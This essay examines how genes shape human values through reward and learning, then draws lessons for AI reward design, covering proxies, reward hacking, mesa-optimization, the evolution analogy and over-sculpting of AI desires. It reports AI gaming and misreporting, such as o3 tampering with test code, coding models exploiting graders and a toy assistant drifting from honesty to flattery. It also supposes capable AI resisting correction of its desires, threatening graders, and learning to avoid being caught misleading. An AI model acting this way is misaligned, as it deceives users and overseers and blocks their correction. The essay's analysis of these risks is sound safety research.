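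It is easy to see how a gene could affect a taste for sugar, but harder to see what it could change to make one voter respect authority more than another. The gene might alter the reward function, but might also alter how the person learns, the body they act with, or how other people treat them.

### Settling into one's own reward function

Steven Byrnes argues that much of the genetic influence on human values works through reward. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he defends two views that many people think are incompatible. One is that genes predict a good deal of adult personality, while parenting has little lasting effect outside cases such as abuse and neglect. The other is that people acquire their goals and preferences by reinforcement learning during their lives, starting from a value function that contains nothing useful.

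The second view sounds like B. F. Skinner's behaviourism, which suggests that parents can shape a child by controlling its rewards. Byrnes thinks this conclusion needs two doubtful assumptions, the first being that parents control the child's reward. Parents can give praise, but the child's own reward function determines whether praise is rewarding. A child who enjoys defiant thoughts is rewarded as each thought occurs, which Byrnes imagines happening 3,000 times a day. Parents might praise the child a few times a day, and sometimes they do so after missing its misbehaviour.

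The second doubtful assumption is that children learn patterns of thought and behaviour and then get stuck with them for life. Byrnes accepts that this sometimes happens, as with regional accents and some childhood phobias. But he thinks people mostly go on learning, so they behave in whatever way suits their reward function around their parents, then among friends, and later in adult society. He thinks this because people change jobs, move, fall in love and meet new ideas. He calls this "shaking the jar", and it gives people a chance to try many ways of living and keep the ones that appeal to them.

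A small calculation shows how learned values could become heritable in this way. Suppose that at 18 a person's attitude to authority depends only on upbringing. Each year after that, the attitude moves 5% of the remaining distance towards the one that best suits the person's inherited reward function. If upbringings and reward functions vary equally and independently, the heritability of the attitude is 0 at 18, 31% at 28 and 76% at 38. If attitudes stopped changing at 18, it would stay at 0.

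Some twin studies show genetic influence on values rising with age. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* describes a study of twins aged from about 9 to 75, in which signs of genetic influence on conservatism appeared only after the age of 20. According to *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems*, the heritability of altruism also tends to increase with age.

*Genetic and environmental influences on the stability of political attitudes* (2024), a twin study, found that environmental factors explained the changes in people's ideology over time. This fits Byrnes's account less well, because in the example genes would explain half of the variation in how much people's attitudes change after 18. The account could still be right if the twins' attitudes had largely settled before the study began, since later changes would then come mostly from events.

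Evidence that adults' values keep changing is also mixed. Byrnes points to American attitudes to gay marriage, which moved from broad opposition to broad acceptance, although some of that shift may come from younger people replacing older ones. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* found that values differed systematically with age among people aged 18 to 75, but the older and younger people also grew up in different times. Many social scientists assume that values stay fairly stable after youth, an idea known as the impressionable-years hypothesis. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* considers the evidence for this scarce and largely inconclusive.

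### Miller's objection to shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published a similar account, shard theory, in 2022. They hold that a person's values are many learned tendencies, each active in certain situations, and that fairly simple inborn reward circuits shape these tendencies during the person's life. They also assume that most of the brain's circuits start out random in their fine detail and acquire their content by learning.

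Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that this is close to a "Blank Slate" theory and does not fit the genetic evidence. He made three main points:

- Studies have found that a wide range of human values are heritable.
- Heritability often rises with age. Miller thought shard theory implied the opposite, with genes setting up the reward system before birth and experience then taking over.
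- Brain imaging studies find genetic influence throughout the brain, including the cortex, the outer layer that shard theory treats as mostly learned.

Pope replied that he would have guessed genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, values included. Shard theory is about how genes act and makes no strong prediction about heritability, though he thought it probably ruled out extreme genetic determinism. He saw no reason why everyone should have the same reward circuits, and he took the breeding of tame foxes as a sign that foxes inherit different ones. But breeding for a behaviour can change the body as well as the motive, as the running mice show, so this inference needs care.

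On age, Pope compared people to artificial learners, which act at random at first, whatever their reward function, and reflect that function more and more in their behaviour as training continues. Byrnes made the same point with an imaginary girl, Alice, whose reward function would make authoritarian ideas appealing. If she never hears them in her sheltered childhood, she will not be an authoritarian child, but she will probably come across them as an adult. Byrnes added that the reward function itself changes with age, as when sex drive rises at puberty.

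Byrnes, discussing brain imaging, distinguished large-scale wiring from fine detail. He thinks genes largely determine which areas of the cortex connect to which, and that this biases each area towards learning certain patterns, though the person still has to learn them. Similarly, a programmer decides how the layers of an artificial neural network connect before the network learns anything.

These replies answer the claim that heritability refutes learning from scratch. In the example of attitudes to authority, people inherit no attitude, yet heritability is still high. Miller's complaint about method is harder to answer. He distinguished a mechanistic Blank Slate theory, about how genes build a brain, from a functional one, which makes little use of what a behaviour evolved to do. Evolutionary psychologists would first ask what problem jealousy solved for our ancestors, and Miller thinks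 labelling jealousy as learned discourages people from asking.

### What the genome can reach

Turner's main argument for simple inborn circuits is in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Suppose programmers want to build an AI system that values trees. Before training, they cannot write code that counts the trees the system believes exist, because they do not know which parts of the network will represent trees.

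Turner thinks the genome has the same difficulty with the idea of death. Byrnes, who broadly agrees, explains the difficulty in terms of neurons. Genes cannot pick out a neuron that will come to represent death and connect it to a fear circuit, because the idea probably involves different neurons in different people. Young children may not have the idea at all. Turner concludes that genes cannot directly specify a circuit that detects thoughts about death, cheating on a partner, or someone else's higher status.

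Genes can, however, build circuits that respond to sensory signals. The nerve cells that carry signals from the eye are in predictable places, so an inborn circuit could release reward in response to a cute face. If Turner is right, inherited differences in abstract values must start from simpler differences, such as differences in these circuits. Byrnes notes that he likes a brand of chocolate, a river, a neighbour and thousands of other things, and that nobody thinks there is a gene for each. Genes that affect taste may contribute to his liking for chocolate.

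Miller answered that genes never need to locate a finished adaptation. They build slightly different brains, and selection keeps the ones that work, as it did with hearts and retinas. This shows that selection can produce adaptations without foresight, but it does not explain how an inborn circuit would find a concept whose location depends on learning. Turner accepted that evolution might have found a workaround. He put the chance that the genome can access several interesting mental events at 4%, then 8%, and finally 3%.

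A reviewer of Turner's essay proposed such a workaround. The brain circuits that regulate the body, including those for fear, are older than the cortex. The cortex learns partly by predicting their signals, so its concepts become connected to them automatically. For example, just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can set off a bodily fear response. Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that it gives the genome meaningful access to abstract concepts.

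If the reviewer is right, a gene that strengthens the fear response could also change a person's feelings about any idea that has come to predict danger. Inherited differences in reward could then plausibly affect political and moral values. But nobody has traced every step of this process for a particular value, and Byrnes says he does not know what kind of reward function would make authoritarian ideas appealing.

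### Learning, bodies and surroundings

People with identical reward functions could still inherit different values because they learn differently. Suppose Ann and Beth enjoy half of the parties they go to, with a reward of 1 for a good party and 0 for a bad one. Ann adjusts her estimate at the same rate after good and bad parties, so it settles around 0.5. Beth's learning rate is twice as high after a bad party as after a good one. Her estimate settles where the two pulls balance:

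good rate × 0.5 × (1 − estimate) = bad rate × 0.5 × estimate

This gives an estimate of 1/3. If an evening at home is worth 0.4 to both women, Ann will usually go out and Beth will usually stay in. Beth appears to find parties less rewarding, and more experience will not correct the difference.

Turner suggests a similar explanation for mathematical ability, which is heritable although there was little selection pressure for it. Some people might inherit better settings for learning in the brain areas that later handle mathematics. *Quantifying the heritability of belief formation* notes that researchers know little about how heritable such basic processes are, because measuring them means giving long tasks to many twins.

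Genes can also change what people learn to fear by changing their bodies rather than their reward functions. One reader of Byrnes's essay pointed out that aggressive people and wild activities are more dangerous for someone who is genetically small and weak. Even if weak and strong people find pain equally unpleasant, the weak have more reason to learn to be fearful. This would appear in questionnaire results as a heritable difference in anxiety.

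Genes also affect people's surroundings. If people were treated badly because of an inherited trait, like the red-haired children in Jencks's example, distrust of strangers could be heritable without any difference in reward functions. Cases where people choose their surroundings are harder to classify. Someone might move to a city because they find novelty rewarding and become more tolerant there, in which case the change is partly due to their reward function. But if they moved because they did well in examinations, the change may be due to inherited abilities.

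### An evolved learner that stopped using reward

Selection can also shape learning so thoroughly that reward plays no part. *Breaching the Bottleneck* (Arnold, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) points out that reward carries little information, because a single number can show how well a learner did but not why. Animals also use inherited assumptions about what causes what. A rat's sickness is more likely to come from something it swallowed than from a flashing light. John Garcia and colleagues found that rats that became sick some time after drinking flavoured water associated the sickness with the flavour, even if they had also heard sounds and seen lights.

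Arnold and colleagues simulated the evolution of such assumptions. An agent starts at the centre of a plane and has ten steps to reach a target one unit away. Its reward at the end is 1 minus the remaining distance. Its view of the plane is rotated by an unknown angle, so it has to learn how its movements correspond to what it sees. If it moves east and the target appears to shift north, then north in its view is really west. A single move could therefore reveal the rotation, while the reward is only one number every ten steps. A standard reinforcement learner needed over 3,000 attempts to learn the task well.

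The agents inherited their starting connections, their rates of learning from reward, and a set of special connections that could change other connections during life. These special connections could respond to what the agent saw and did but not to the reward. The program evolved 100 agents for 1,500 generations and scored each on 64 rotations, with 50 attempts at each.

In the run that Arnold and colleagues analysed most closely, reward learning appeared by generation 3. The special connections began to help at generation 5 and could support learning by themselves from about generation 10. Reward learning then faded, and its effect on the connections was zero by the end. All five runs followed a similar course. The final agent scored over 0.9 after five attempts and levelled off after ten, so it learned about 300 times as fast as the standard learner. When agents could not learn from reward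 at any stage, evolution made no progress. Evolution therefore needed reward learning to discover what agents should learn, but agents could learn it without reward once evolution had built in the right assumptions.

Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the simulation are biologically implausible. In half of the mutations to the special connections' weights, the program adjusted the child's connections to reproduce what its parent had learned, which natural selection does not do. The task was also simple, though the method worked in a three-dimensional version too.

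The final agents still head for the target, but reward has no effect on what they learn. Their goal has become part of the inherited learning rule. If people's learning rules contain goals in this way, two people could pursue different things without differing in reward. The simulation shows that a learner can work this way, but it is not evidence about how human values vary.

### Why choices seldom reveal the reward

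An observer who knew exactly how someone learned could work out a good deal about their reward function from their choices. In practice, the observer knows neither the person's reward function nor how they learn, and different combinations of the two can lead to the same behaviour. For example, Wiewiora showed that adding shaping rewards can have the same effect on behaviour as changing a learner's starting value estimates.

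Other starting estimates can look like a reward for a while. Suppose two children can play in a familiar playground, worth 0.5 per visit, or a new one, worth 0.3. Both expect the new one to be worth 1. The second child also inherits a lasting bonus of 0.4 for visiting the new playground, which makes it worth 0.7 to that child. If each adjusts its estimate by a tenth of the error after every daily visit, both choose the new playground for the first 12 days. On day 13, the first child's estimate is just under 0.5, so it returns to the familiar playground, while the second keeps visiting the new one. Someone who watched only the first 12 days would see no difference between the children's choices.

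Byrnes also argues that we can learn little about people's reward functions from what they never try. In his view, whether a woman takes cocaine depends on whether the thought of taking it appeals to her at that moment. She might never want it, even if it would be highly rewarding for her brain.

### Observations that would help

Newborns have had little time to learn, choose their surroundings or provoke different treatment. But a reward function cannot guide a learner until the learner has received some reward, so a preference at first sight suggests an inborn starting value or reflex. Testing what a newborn will learn to work for would be more informative, as with the newly hatched chicks.

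Watching how a difference changes with experience would rule out other explanations. If two groups had the same surroundings for a long time, the main possibilities predict the following:

| Inherited difference | Before any experience | After long, equal experience |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | No difference in behaviour | Difference appears and lasts |
| Starting estimates | Difference | Difference fades |
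| Learning rates or rules | No difference | Difference appears and can last |
| Body | No difference in learned fears | Difference lasts while the body changes the consequences |
| Treatment by other people | No difference | No difference, because treatment was equal |

Differences in reward and differences in learning give the same pattern in this table, so separating them takes another test. An animal that finds something rewarding should learn almost any action that produces it, while a specialised learning rule should help only with the kind of task it evolved for. An unusual learning rate, like Beth's, should affect learning about money and food as well as parties. Researchers could also check whether the heritability of fearfulness shrinks when they compare people of similar strength.

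Studies of twins raised apart come closest to such a test for adult values. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* reports a heritability of 56% for conservatism in one study of these twins. Growing up apart removes the effect of a shared home, but identical twins still have similar bodies, may provoke similar treatment and may choose similar surroundings.

Genetic data could narrow the possibilities further. Live Science's *1 million people's genes reveal the heritability of the Big Five* describes a meta-analysis that linked over 1,200 genes to the five main personality traits. If the genes behind a trait were mostly active in taste or smell receptors, inherited differences in that trait would probably lie in the inputs to reward. Activity in the dopamine system would be harder to interpret, because a gene active there could change what a person finds rewarding, how fast they learn from rewards,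 or both.

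## What follows for the rewards given to AI systems

People who train AI systems by reinforcement learning have to choose a reward function, usually for a goal they cannot state exactly. Evolution provides the longest record of reward functions in capable learners, and writers on AI safety have drawn several lessons from it. How far each lesson holds depends on how closely AI training resembles animal evolution.

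### When a helpful proxy becomes a target

In the foraging experiments, agents ate far more worms when they were rewarded mostly for something other than eating worms. The best reward for training therefore need not be the designer's goal. A weak learner often needs a proxy, meaning a reward that stands in for the goal, if the goal itself rarely gives a signal. For example, the Capture the Flag agents trained only on the result of each game learned nothing.

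Proxies help less as learners improve. In the six-cell corridor, the bonus for neglected cells helped an agent that planned one move ahead but not one that planned five moves ahead. If Sorg's conjecture is right, an unbounded learner gains nothing from any proxy. Some proxies also become harmful, because a stronger learner finds ways to collect the reward that a weaker one misses. For example, the Acrobot reward for height helped a crude learner, but a learner that could hold the tip just under the line would have no reason to cross it.

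*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a three-state world in which this harm is as large as it can be. The common state gives a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε. A successful attempt takes the agent to a state that is only a means and gives a reward of −1. The agent can stay there indefinitely or move on to the end, which gives a large reward M and sends the agent back to the common state.

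Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the means and one at the end, so it earns (100 − 1) ÷ 102 = 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer's reward function is 95% the true reward and 5% the value function. If the common state has a value of 0, the means has a value of about 97, because the end comes right after it. The proxy reward at the means is then 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 97 = 3.9.

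| Policy | Average proxy reward per step | Average true reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Stay at the means | 3.9 | −1 |

No policy can do worse than −1. Marklund and colleagues prove that the agent will stay at the means, however small the share of value in the mixture, if M is large enough and ε small enough. A learner that has not yet discovered that it can stay there could still benefit from the extra reward, so the designer might see only an improvement in early tests.

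Potential-based shaping, which pays nothing for staying put, avoids this fault, as it did in Dabney and Barto's three-room grid.

Designers can make the mistake without writing a reward by hand. In a common method, people compare two short stretches of behaviour, and a program fits a reward function to their choices. The program treats each choice as if it depended only on the rewards within the two stretches. But someone who dislikes vegetables may choose them over ice cream for the sake of later health. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people consider the future in this way when comparing single steps, the fitted reward function will be the value function plus a constant, given enough data. Longer stretches give a mixture of reward and value. Their theorems about the resulting harm cover only the three-state world, and they expect real reward functions to mix reward and value less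 neatly.

### Reward hacking as a failure of the outer loop

Reward hacking, or specification gaming, means getting a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. In one case, a boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A textbook example is a vacuum cleaner that throws out its dust to collect it again.

In the optimal rewards problem, the designer's measure is right by definition and the agent is limited. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies the opposite case, where the designer is limited and makes mistakes. A stronger learner needs a proxy less to make up for its own limits, but the designer's mistakes remain, and it is more likely to find them.

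An outer loop that scored whole training runs by the designer's real goal would reject the boat's reward, since a boat that circles never wins. So if a finished system hacks its reward, something was wrong with the outer loop. The designers may have written one reward function without comparing it to others. They may have scored the runs by points instead of wins, in which case no search over rewards could have helped. Or they may have tested the reward with a weaker learner, or only in situations where earning the most points also meant winning.

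A similar gap between score and goal arises when language models write software. A grader runs tests and rewards the model for each one that passes, while the user needs a program that works. In *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Alex Turner accepts that language models of that period tended to game specifications. A commenter on the essay gives the example of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which pursued "the task" in a sense closer to the reward than to what people meant, and sometimes tampered with the testing code. By April 2026, Wang, Tian and colleagues had surveyed the mechanisms of reward hacking in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

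One remedy limits how far training can change behaviour. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, takes a proxy to be a reward that agrees with the true objective within a certain range of behaviour. Hacking occurs when the system pursues the proxy outside that range and does worse on the true objective. Laidlaw proposes balancing the proxy reward against closeness to a reference behaviour, and reports better results than existing methods in realistic tests.

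Developers who train language models on human feedback already do something like this. Byrnes (2025) writes in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that they usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's answer probabilities move away from a reference model's. Suppose the reference model cheats on 1% of tasks, and cheating adds 1 to the reward. If the penalty has weight λ, the best policy multiplies the odds of cheating by e^(1/λ). The model would cheat on 7% of tasks with λ = 0.5, and on 99.6% with λ = 0.1. A heavy penalty keeps cheating rare, but it also limits improvements that rely on behavior the reference model seldom showed.

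### From fitness to reward, and from reward to goals

Evolved animals do not pursue fitness. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, used this fact to explain how training could produce a system with a goal of its own. They call something an optimizer if it searches internally among possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective. A bottle cap keeps water in because a person designed it to, but it is not an optimizer, since it does not search for anything. A training algorithm searches among possible settings of a neural network, and they call it the base optimizer. If the trained network also works by searching, it is a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", and its objective may differ from the training algorithm's.

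In one example, an agent learns to solve mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. Every door in training is red. An agent that looks for doors and one that looks for red things earn the same reward in training, and they behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

Hubinger and colleagues give evolution as an existing example of mesa-optimization. Evolution is the base optimizer, human brains are mesa-optimizers, and people who decide not to have children follow their own objectives at the expense of evolution's. The researchers call the analogy "evocative" and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny, but they consider it to some extent an existence proof.

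The example runs together two gaps:

| Gap | In people | In AI training |
|---|---|---|
| From fitness, or the designer's goal, to the reward function | Sex is rewarding even when it cannot lead to children | A grader pays for a program that passes its tests by a trick |
| From the reward function to learned goals | A person never tries cigarettes, although nicotine would be rewarding | An agent that earned its reward at red doors goes to other red objects |

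Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two alignment problems in AI. Outer alignment means matching the training objective to what the programmers intend, and inner alignment means matching the system's own objective to the training objective. Their evolutionary example treats fitness as the training objective, so any mismatch between fitness and human goals counts as an inner failure. If we treat the inborn reward function as the training objective instead, contraception becomes an outer failure, because a couple who use it still receive the reward. This choice affects the remedy. A better reward function would narrow the first gap in the table, while the second calls for different training experiences or a different learning algorithm.

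Turner doubts that designers should try to close both gaps completely. According to CHAI's summary of *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), he rejects the strategy of capturing what people want in a loss function, training the AI on it, and getting the AI to care only about optimizing it. He argues that every step involves a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption.

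Turner had already questioned whether trained systems seek reward at all, in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In a policy-gradient update, the reward only sets how far the network moves towards the action it just took. Nothing in the formula requires the network to represent the reward, let alone pursue it. Turner would call an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably chose getting the reward over, for example, eating a pizza that brought no reward. In a 2023 note, he limited the argument to policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the world.

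Byrnes considers a different kind of learner, which plans with a model and uses a learned value function to choose its plans. This function predicts reward better as the agent learns, so the agent's desires move closer to the reward function, including its errors. He and Turner therefore disagree partly about which algorithm future systems will use.

After seeing the reward hacking of 2025, Turner drafted a partial concession, then concluded that the hacking did not bear on his claim. A model that tampers with tests may be trying to make them pass rather than to raise its reward. The commenter who wrote about o3 also doubts that it would short-circuit its own reward signal if it could. But he thinks that if the trend from GPT-3 to o3 continued, reinforcement learning would become unsafe for much the same reasons as if models did seek reward. A broken program is just as bad for the user whichever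 aim the model had. The distinction matters more for predicting what a model will do when it can access the reward signal directly.

### Objections to the evolution analogy

Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that human evolution should not affect our expectations about AI. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly spread to many new domains while the methods that kept it safe stop working. People who predict it often cite how quickly human abilities grew.

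Pope attributes that speed to culture, which lets humans pass on some of what they learn. In most species, everything an animal has learned is lost when it dies, and only genes pass to the next generation. At two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation of 20 years, while evolution makes one. Even if only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns survives in culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. AI developers have no comparable speedup available, because they already put most of their computing into one large training run instead of an outer search over many small ones.

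He makes a similar argument about goals. Every person learns from birth, so modern people are a new training run of the same kind of learner in different surroundings, not systems that trained in the ancestral environment and then entered the modern one. To repeat evolution's failure, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose reward ignores the developer's aims, give it billions of times as much optimization as the outer loop, and leave it unsupervised.

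*The evolution argument sucks* (2026) adds that evolution produces genomes, while AI training adjusts something closer to a finished brain. It may be impossible for any genome to make an adult care about a goal as abstract as genetic fitness, whatever the environment. If so, evolution's failure to find one is weak evidence about training, which does not face the same restriction. The essay also argues that direct evidence about the behavior of trained models now outweighs any broad analogy.

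Whether humans count as a failure is also debatable. According to the same essay, most people want future people like themselves to exist, and their other drives helped produce industrial civilisation and a much larger population. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* points out that human intelligence greatly increased fitness. If intelligence usually led species to act against their own fitness, we should find traces of others that became intelligent and then died out. But only one lineage is known to have reached human-level intelligence, so the evidence is a single case whose outcome is not yet known.

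Other writers think the critics claim too much. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* objects that if explaining one episode of human history were enough to rule out citing evolution, it would also rule out almost every other argument from past cases. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue, one speaker expects that the goals of the first very capable AI will not resemble its training objective at all. The other replies that developers train systems for specific tasks all the time and get what they trained for. Both can be right, since a system can do its training task well and still behave unexpectedly in other situations.

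That weaker claim does not depend on evolution. A commenter on the 2026 essay argues that knowing that training produced a good score does not tell us how the system achieves it, so we cannot safely predict its behaviour in new situations without further study. The red doors and evolution are both examples of this. Even the essay accepts that a process which selects things by some criterion can produce things with other goals.

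Pope's objections are weakest against searches for reward functions. In the three-object room of Zheng and colleagues, only the reward function carried over from one life to the next, which is close to Pope's description of evolution. He doubts that developers would find such training efficient at scale, and cites a meta-learning method whose inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much computing as its outer loop. Later researchers got about the same performance with almost none of the inner-loop computing. If developers do use such searches to find reward functions for capable systems, evolution will be a better guide to the results than it is for ordinary language models.

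Pope prefers to compare the ordinary training of AI systems to a single human life, in which inborn reward circuits shape learned values. This comparison concerns only the gap between reward and goals, not fitness. Byrnes's account of heritability suggests that the gap narrows as adults settle into what they find rewarding, but his example of a woman who never wants cocaine shows that part of it can last a lifetime.

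### Rewards outside the worlds that shaped them

A reward function is optimal for a particular range of environments. A liking for sweetness served human ancestors well when sugar came mainly in fruit and honey. Now that sugar is plentiful, the same liking leads many people to eat more of it than is good for them.

Contraception is a less clear example. It lets people have the reward of sex without the children that usually followed in the past. But people limited the size of their families long before modern methods, sometimes by neglecting or killing infants, so reproduction never depended on the sex drive alone. People also want children and enjoy looking after them. Those drives still operate, and a fall in births may partly reflect how they weigh against other rewards in modern conditions.

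Inverse reward design offers a way for an artificial agent to allow for such changes. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt, so her reward function contains no sensible value for lava, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive straight into lava. The robot should instead treat the function as evidence about what Alice wants, given the environment she expected.

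The method assumes that a designer is likely to pick a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in the training world:

P(proxy, given the true reward) ∝ exp(β × true reward that the proxy earns in training)

Here β measures how good the designer is at choosing. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer from the proxy how likely each possible true reward is. Since the training world contains no lava, every possible value for lava would have produced the same behaviour there. The proxy therefore leaves the robot as unsure of lava's value as before.

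Suppose the true reward for a lava square is −20, 0 or 20, with equal probability, and every step costs 1. The straight path takes four steps, one of them on lava, and the detour takes six:

| Reward for lava | Straight path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −24 | −6 |
| 0 | −4 | −6 |
| 20 | 16 | −6 |
| Average | −4 | −6 |
| Worst case | −24 | −6 |

A robot that maximizes the average over the possible rewards goes through the lava, as it would with no uncertainty about the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot plan for the worst case among those rewards, and it takes the detour.

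In their simulations, this robot avoided lava far more often than one that followed the proxy literally. They also modelled reward hacking, using two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, some new squares registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The literal robot went to them, while the cautious one went to a square that both sensors identified as the target. In a harder version, the robot had only 50 raw measurements per square and no label for lava. It still mostly avoided lava when the proxy depended directly on the measurements. Both robots did worse when the proxy depended on a classifier with labels for only the three safe terrains. The literal robot did so because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The cautious robot's inference was harder because it had to find a weighting of the raw measurements that matched behaviour planned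 from the classifier's labels, and work out how unsure to be about it.

The same caution would make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Almost every request to a language model differs somewhat from its training, so a model that avoided everything unfamiliar would be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask the designer about the rewards it is unsure of. Their method assumes that a weighted sum of known features can express the true reward, and that the designer's errors are random, not systematic.

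A taste for sweetness can be read as evidence that sweet things were worth eating where our ancestors lived, but not as evidence about soft drinks. People can reason like this and eat less sugar, but they have to reconstruct the ancestral environment from fossils and guesswork. A developer, by contrast, can record the situations in which a reward function was tried.

### Several rewards and several seeds

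Kanagawa and Doya's simulated prey evolved a fear of predators in three runs and a liking for the sight of them in two. A researcher who had run the simulation once would have seen only one of these outcomes and might have assumed it always occurs. A developer runs the same risk by training one system with one reward function and one random seed, the number that determines the chance events in training.

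Suppose that some fraction of seeds would produce a particular fault. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, a developer needs this many runs:

| Share of seeds with the fault | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Developers cannot afford 59 runs of a very large model, so they would have to rely on smaller models. Pope notes that OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. Faults may be harder to predict from smaller models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than they expected to produce reward hacking by reinforcement learning. They suspect this is because Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize hacking from one problem to another. When they instead trained models on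 examples of hacking, the GPT-OSS family generalized it much more readily. A reward that looks safe with one family of models may therefore be unsafe with another, as one would expect if the best reward depends on the learner.

Running more seeds also cannot reveal a fault that all the runs share, such as a loophole in the grader that every run has the same incentive to find. Agreement between independent runs still points to a cause in the reward or the environment. Abrantes and colleagues give the biological example of eyes, which evolved independently at least fifty times. Disagreement points to chance events in training. A developer can vary the seed and the reward function separately to find out which matters more for a given behaviour.

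Two systems that score equally in training can perform differently when conditions change. The robots that Montes-Gonzalez evolved scored almost the same in their original arena but very differently in a larger one. Tests that compare candidate rewards therefore need to include conditions that differ from those in training.

A population of animals with different drives has some protection, because a change that ruins animals with one drive may spare those with another. If a company deploys many copies of one model, a single fault affects every copy. Deploying a mixture of models would not be a simple improvement, though. Selection removes bad variants when the animals that carry them die, which may be after they have done damage, whereas developers want to catch a dangerous system before they release it.

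### What designers can do and selection cannot

Selection acts only through births and deaths, whereas designers can inspect a system during training, correct the reward halfway, stop the run or return to an earlier copy. These are large advantages, but they depend on the designers noticing a problem and on the system not preventing the correction. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he does not want to become addicted, and he expects a sufficiently capable AI to likewise avoid experiences that would change its desires. This would help if its desires were good, but it would be harmful if the designers were trying to correct them.

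Language models also learn from human text before they receive any reward. A newborn monkey has to learn by trial what triggers its rewards, whereas a language model can already describe honesty, cheating and the purpose of a coding test when its reward training starts. A commenter on Byrnes's essay argues that models such as Claude Opus can reason about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases using intuitions from this text and from later training on a written set of principles. He thinks that people, too, get much of their morality from culture and reasoning, since inborn compassion did not stop people who lived alongside slaves from accepting slavery.

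Byrnes anticipates part of this argument. A model may judge a strange science-fiction scenario well because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. In his view, such a scenario does not test how the model would handle a situation as new to it as today's world would be to an ancient Egyptian.

The source of the reward differs as well. Taste receptors respond to molecules, and Turner doubts that genes can tie rewards to abstract ideas such as cheating. People who rate answers, and models trained to imitate their ratings, can judge whether an answer is honest or kind. But a learner can influence a grader in ways it cannot influence a taste receptor. A model may be able to persuade a grader that poor work is good or, in Byrnes's extreme example, threaten the people who give the feedback.

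Some writers hope to give AI systems drives modelled on human social instincts. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* raises the possibility that human honesty and helpfulness depend on a balance of power between people, and that balance would not exist between people and a much more capable AI. Evolution may have produced the drives behind these traits only for dealings between people of roughly equal power.

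### Too much learning or too little

Byrnes combines these problems in an argument about when an AI's desires should stop changing. He considers a hypothetical "brain-like" artificial general intelligence, which learns and plans roughly as he thinks people do. One learning algorithm would update its knowledge of the world, and another would update its desires from reward. For example, a person gains knowledge by hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda and gains a new desire by enjoying a new activity.

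If the second algorithm keeps running, the system's desires fit the reward function ever more closely, and the system learns to exploit the function's errors. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. Stopping the algorithm early may leave the system with incomplete or accidental desires, which he calls under-sculpting.

A simple example shows how a learner's behaviour can depend on both when training stops and the random seed. Suppose an AI assistant can give honest answers, which earn an average reward of 0.8 from a grader, or flattering ones, which earn 1. It has already learned the value of honesty and starts with an estimate of 0 for flattery. At first it tries flattery only at random, on average one step in 20, and each trial moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards 1. The estimate is 0.79 after 15 trials and 0.81 after 16, at which point the assistant starts to prefer flattery. It will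 almost certainly still prefer honesty if the designers stop the updates at step 100, but almost certainly prefer flattery if they stop at step 1,000. At step 300 it has made about 15 trials on average, and roughly four seeds in ten will produce an assistant that prefers flattery.

Designers who knew all this would stop at step 100, but they could also correct the grader. Byrnes thinks that stopping all updates at a fixed time is too crude, and that the usual argument for early stopping does not apply. In ordinary machine learning, early updates tend to capture the true pattern and later ones the noise, but here the system may not learn the intended desire first. He suspects that a system would learn not to get caught misleading people before it learned not to mislead them, because being caught has an immediate effect on how people behave.

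Under-sculpting makes the outcome depend on the order of experiences and even on the random seed, though Byrnes considers this the smaller problem. The larger one is that concepts change as a system learns. Designers might find the system's concept of "human flourishing" and make it a permanent desire. When new technology creates cases in which the usual signs of flourishing conflict, a person can consult their own social instincts, but the system could use only its existing associations. Some people expect this to lead to a disaster as complete as the one they expect from over-sculpting, while others expect gradual errors or a good future that falls short of what was possible. Byrnes leans towards the more severe outcome but admits he has no crisp argument for it.

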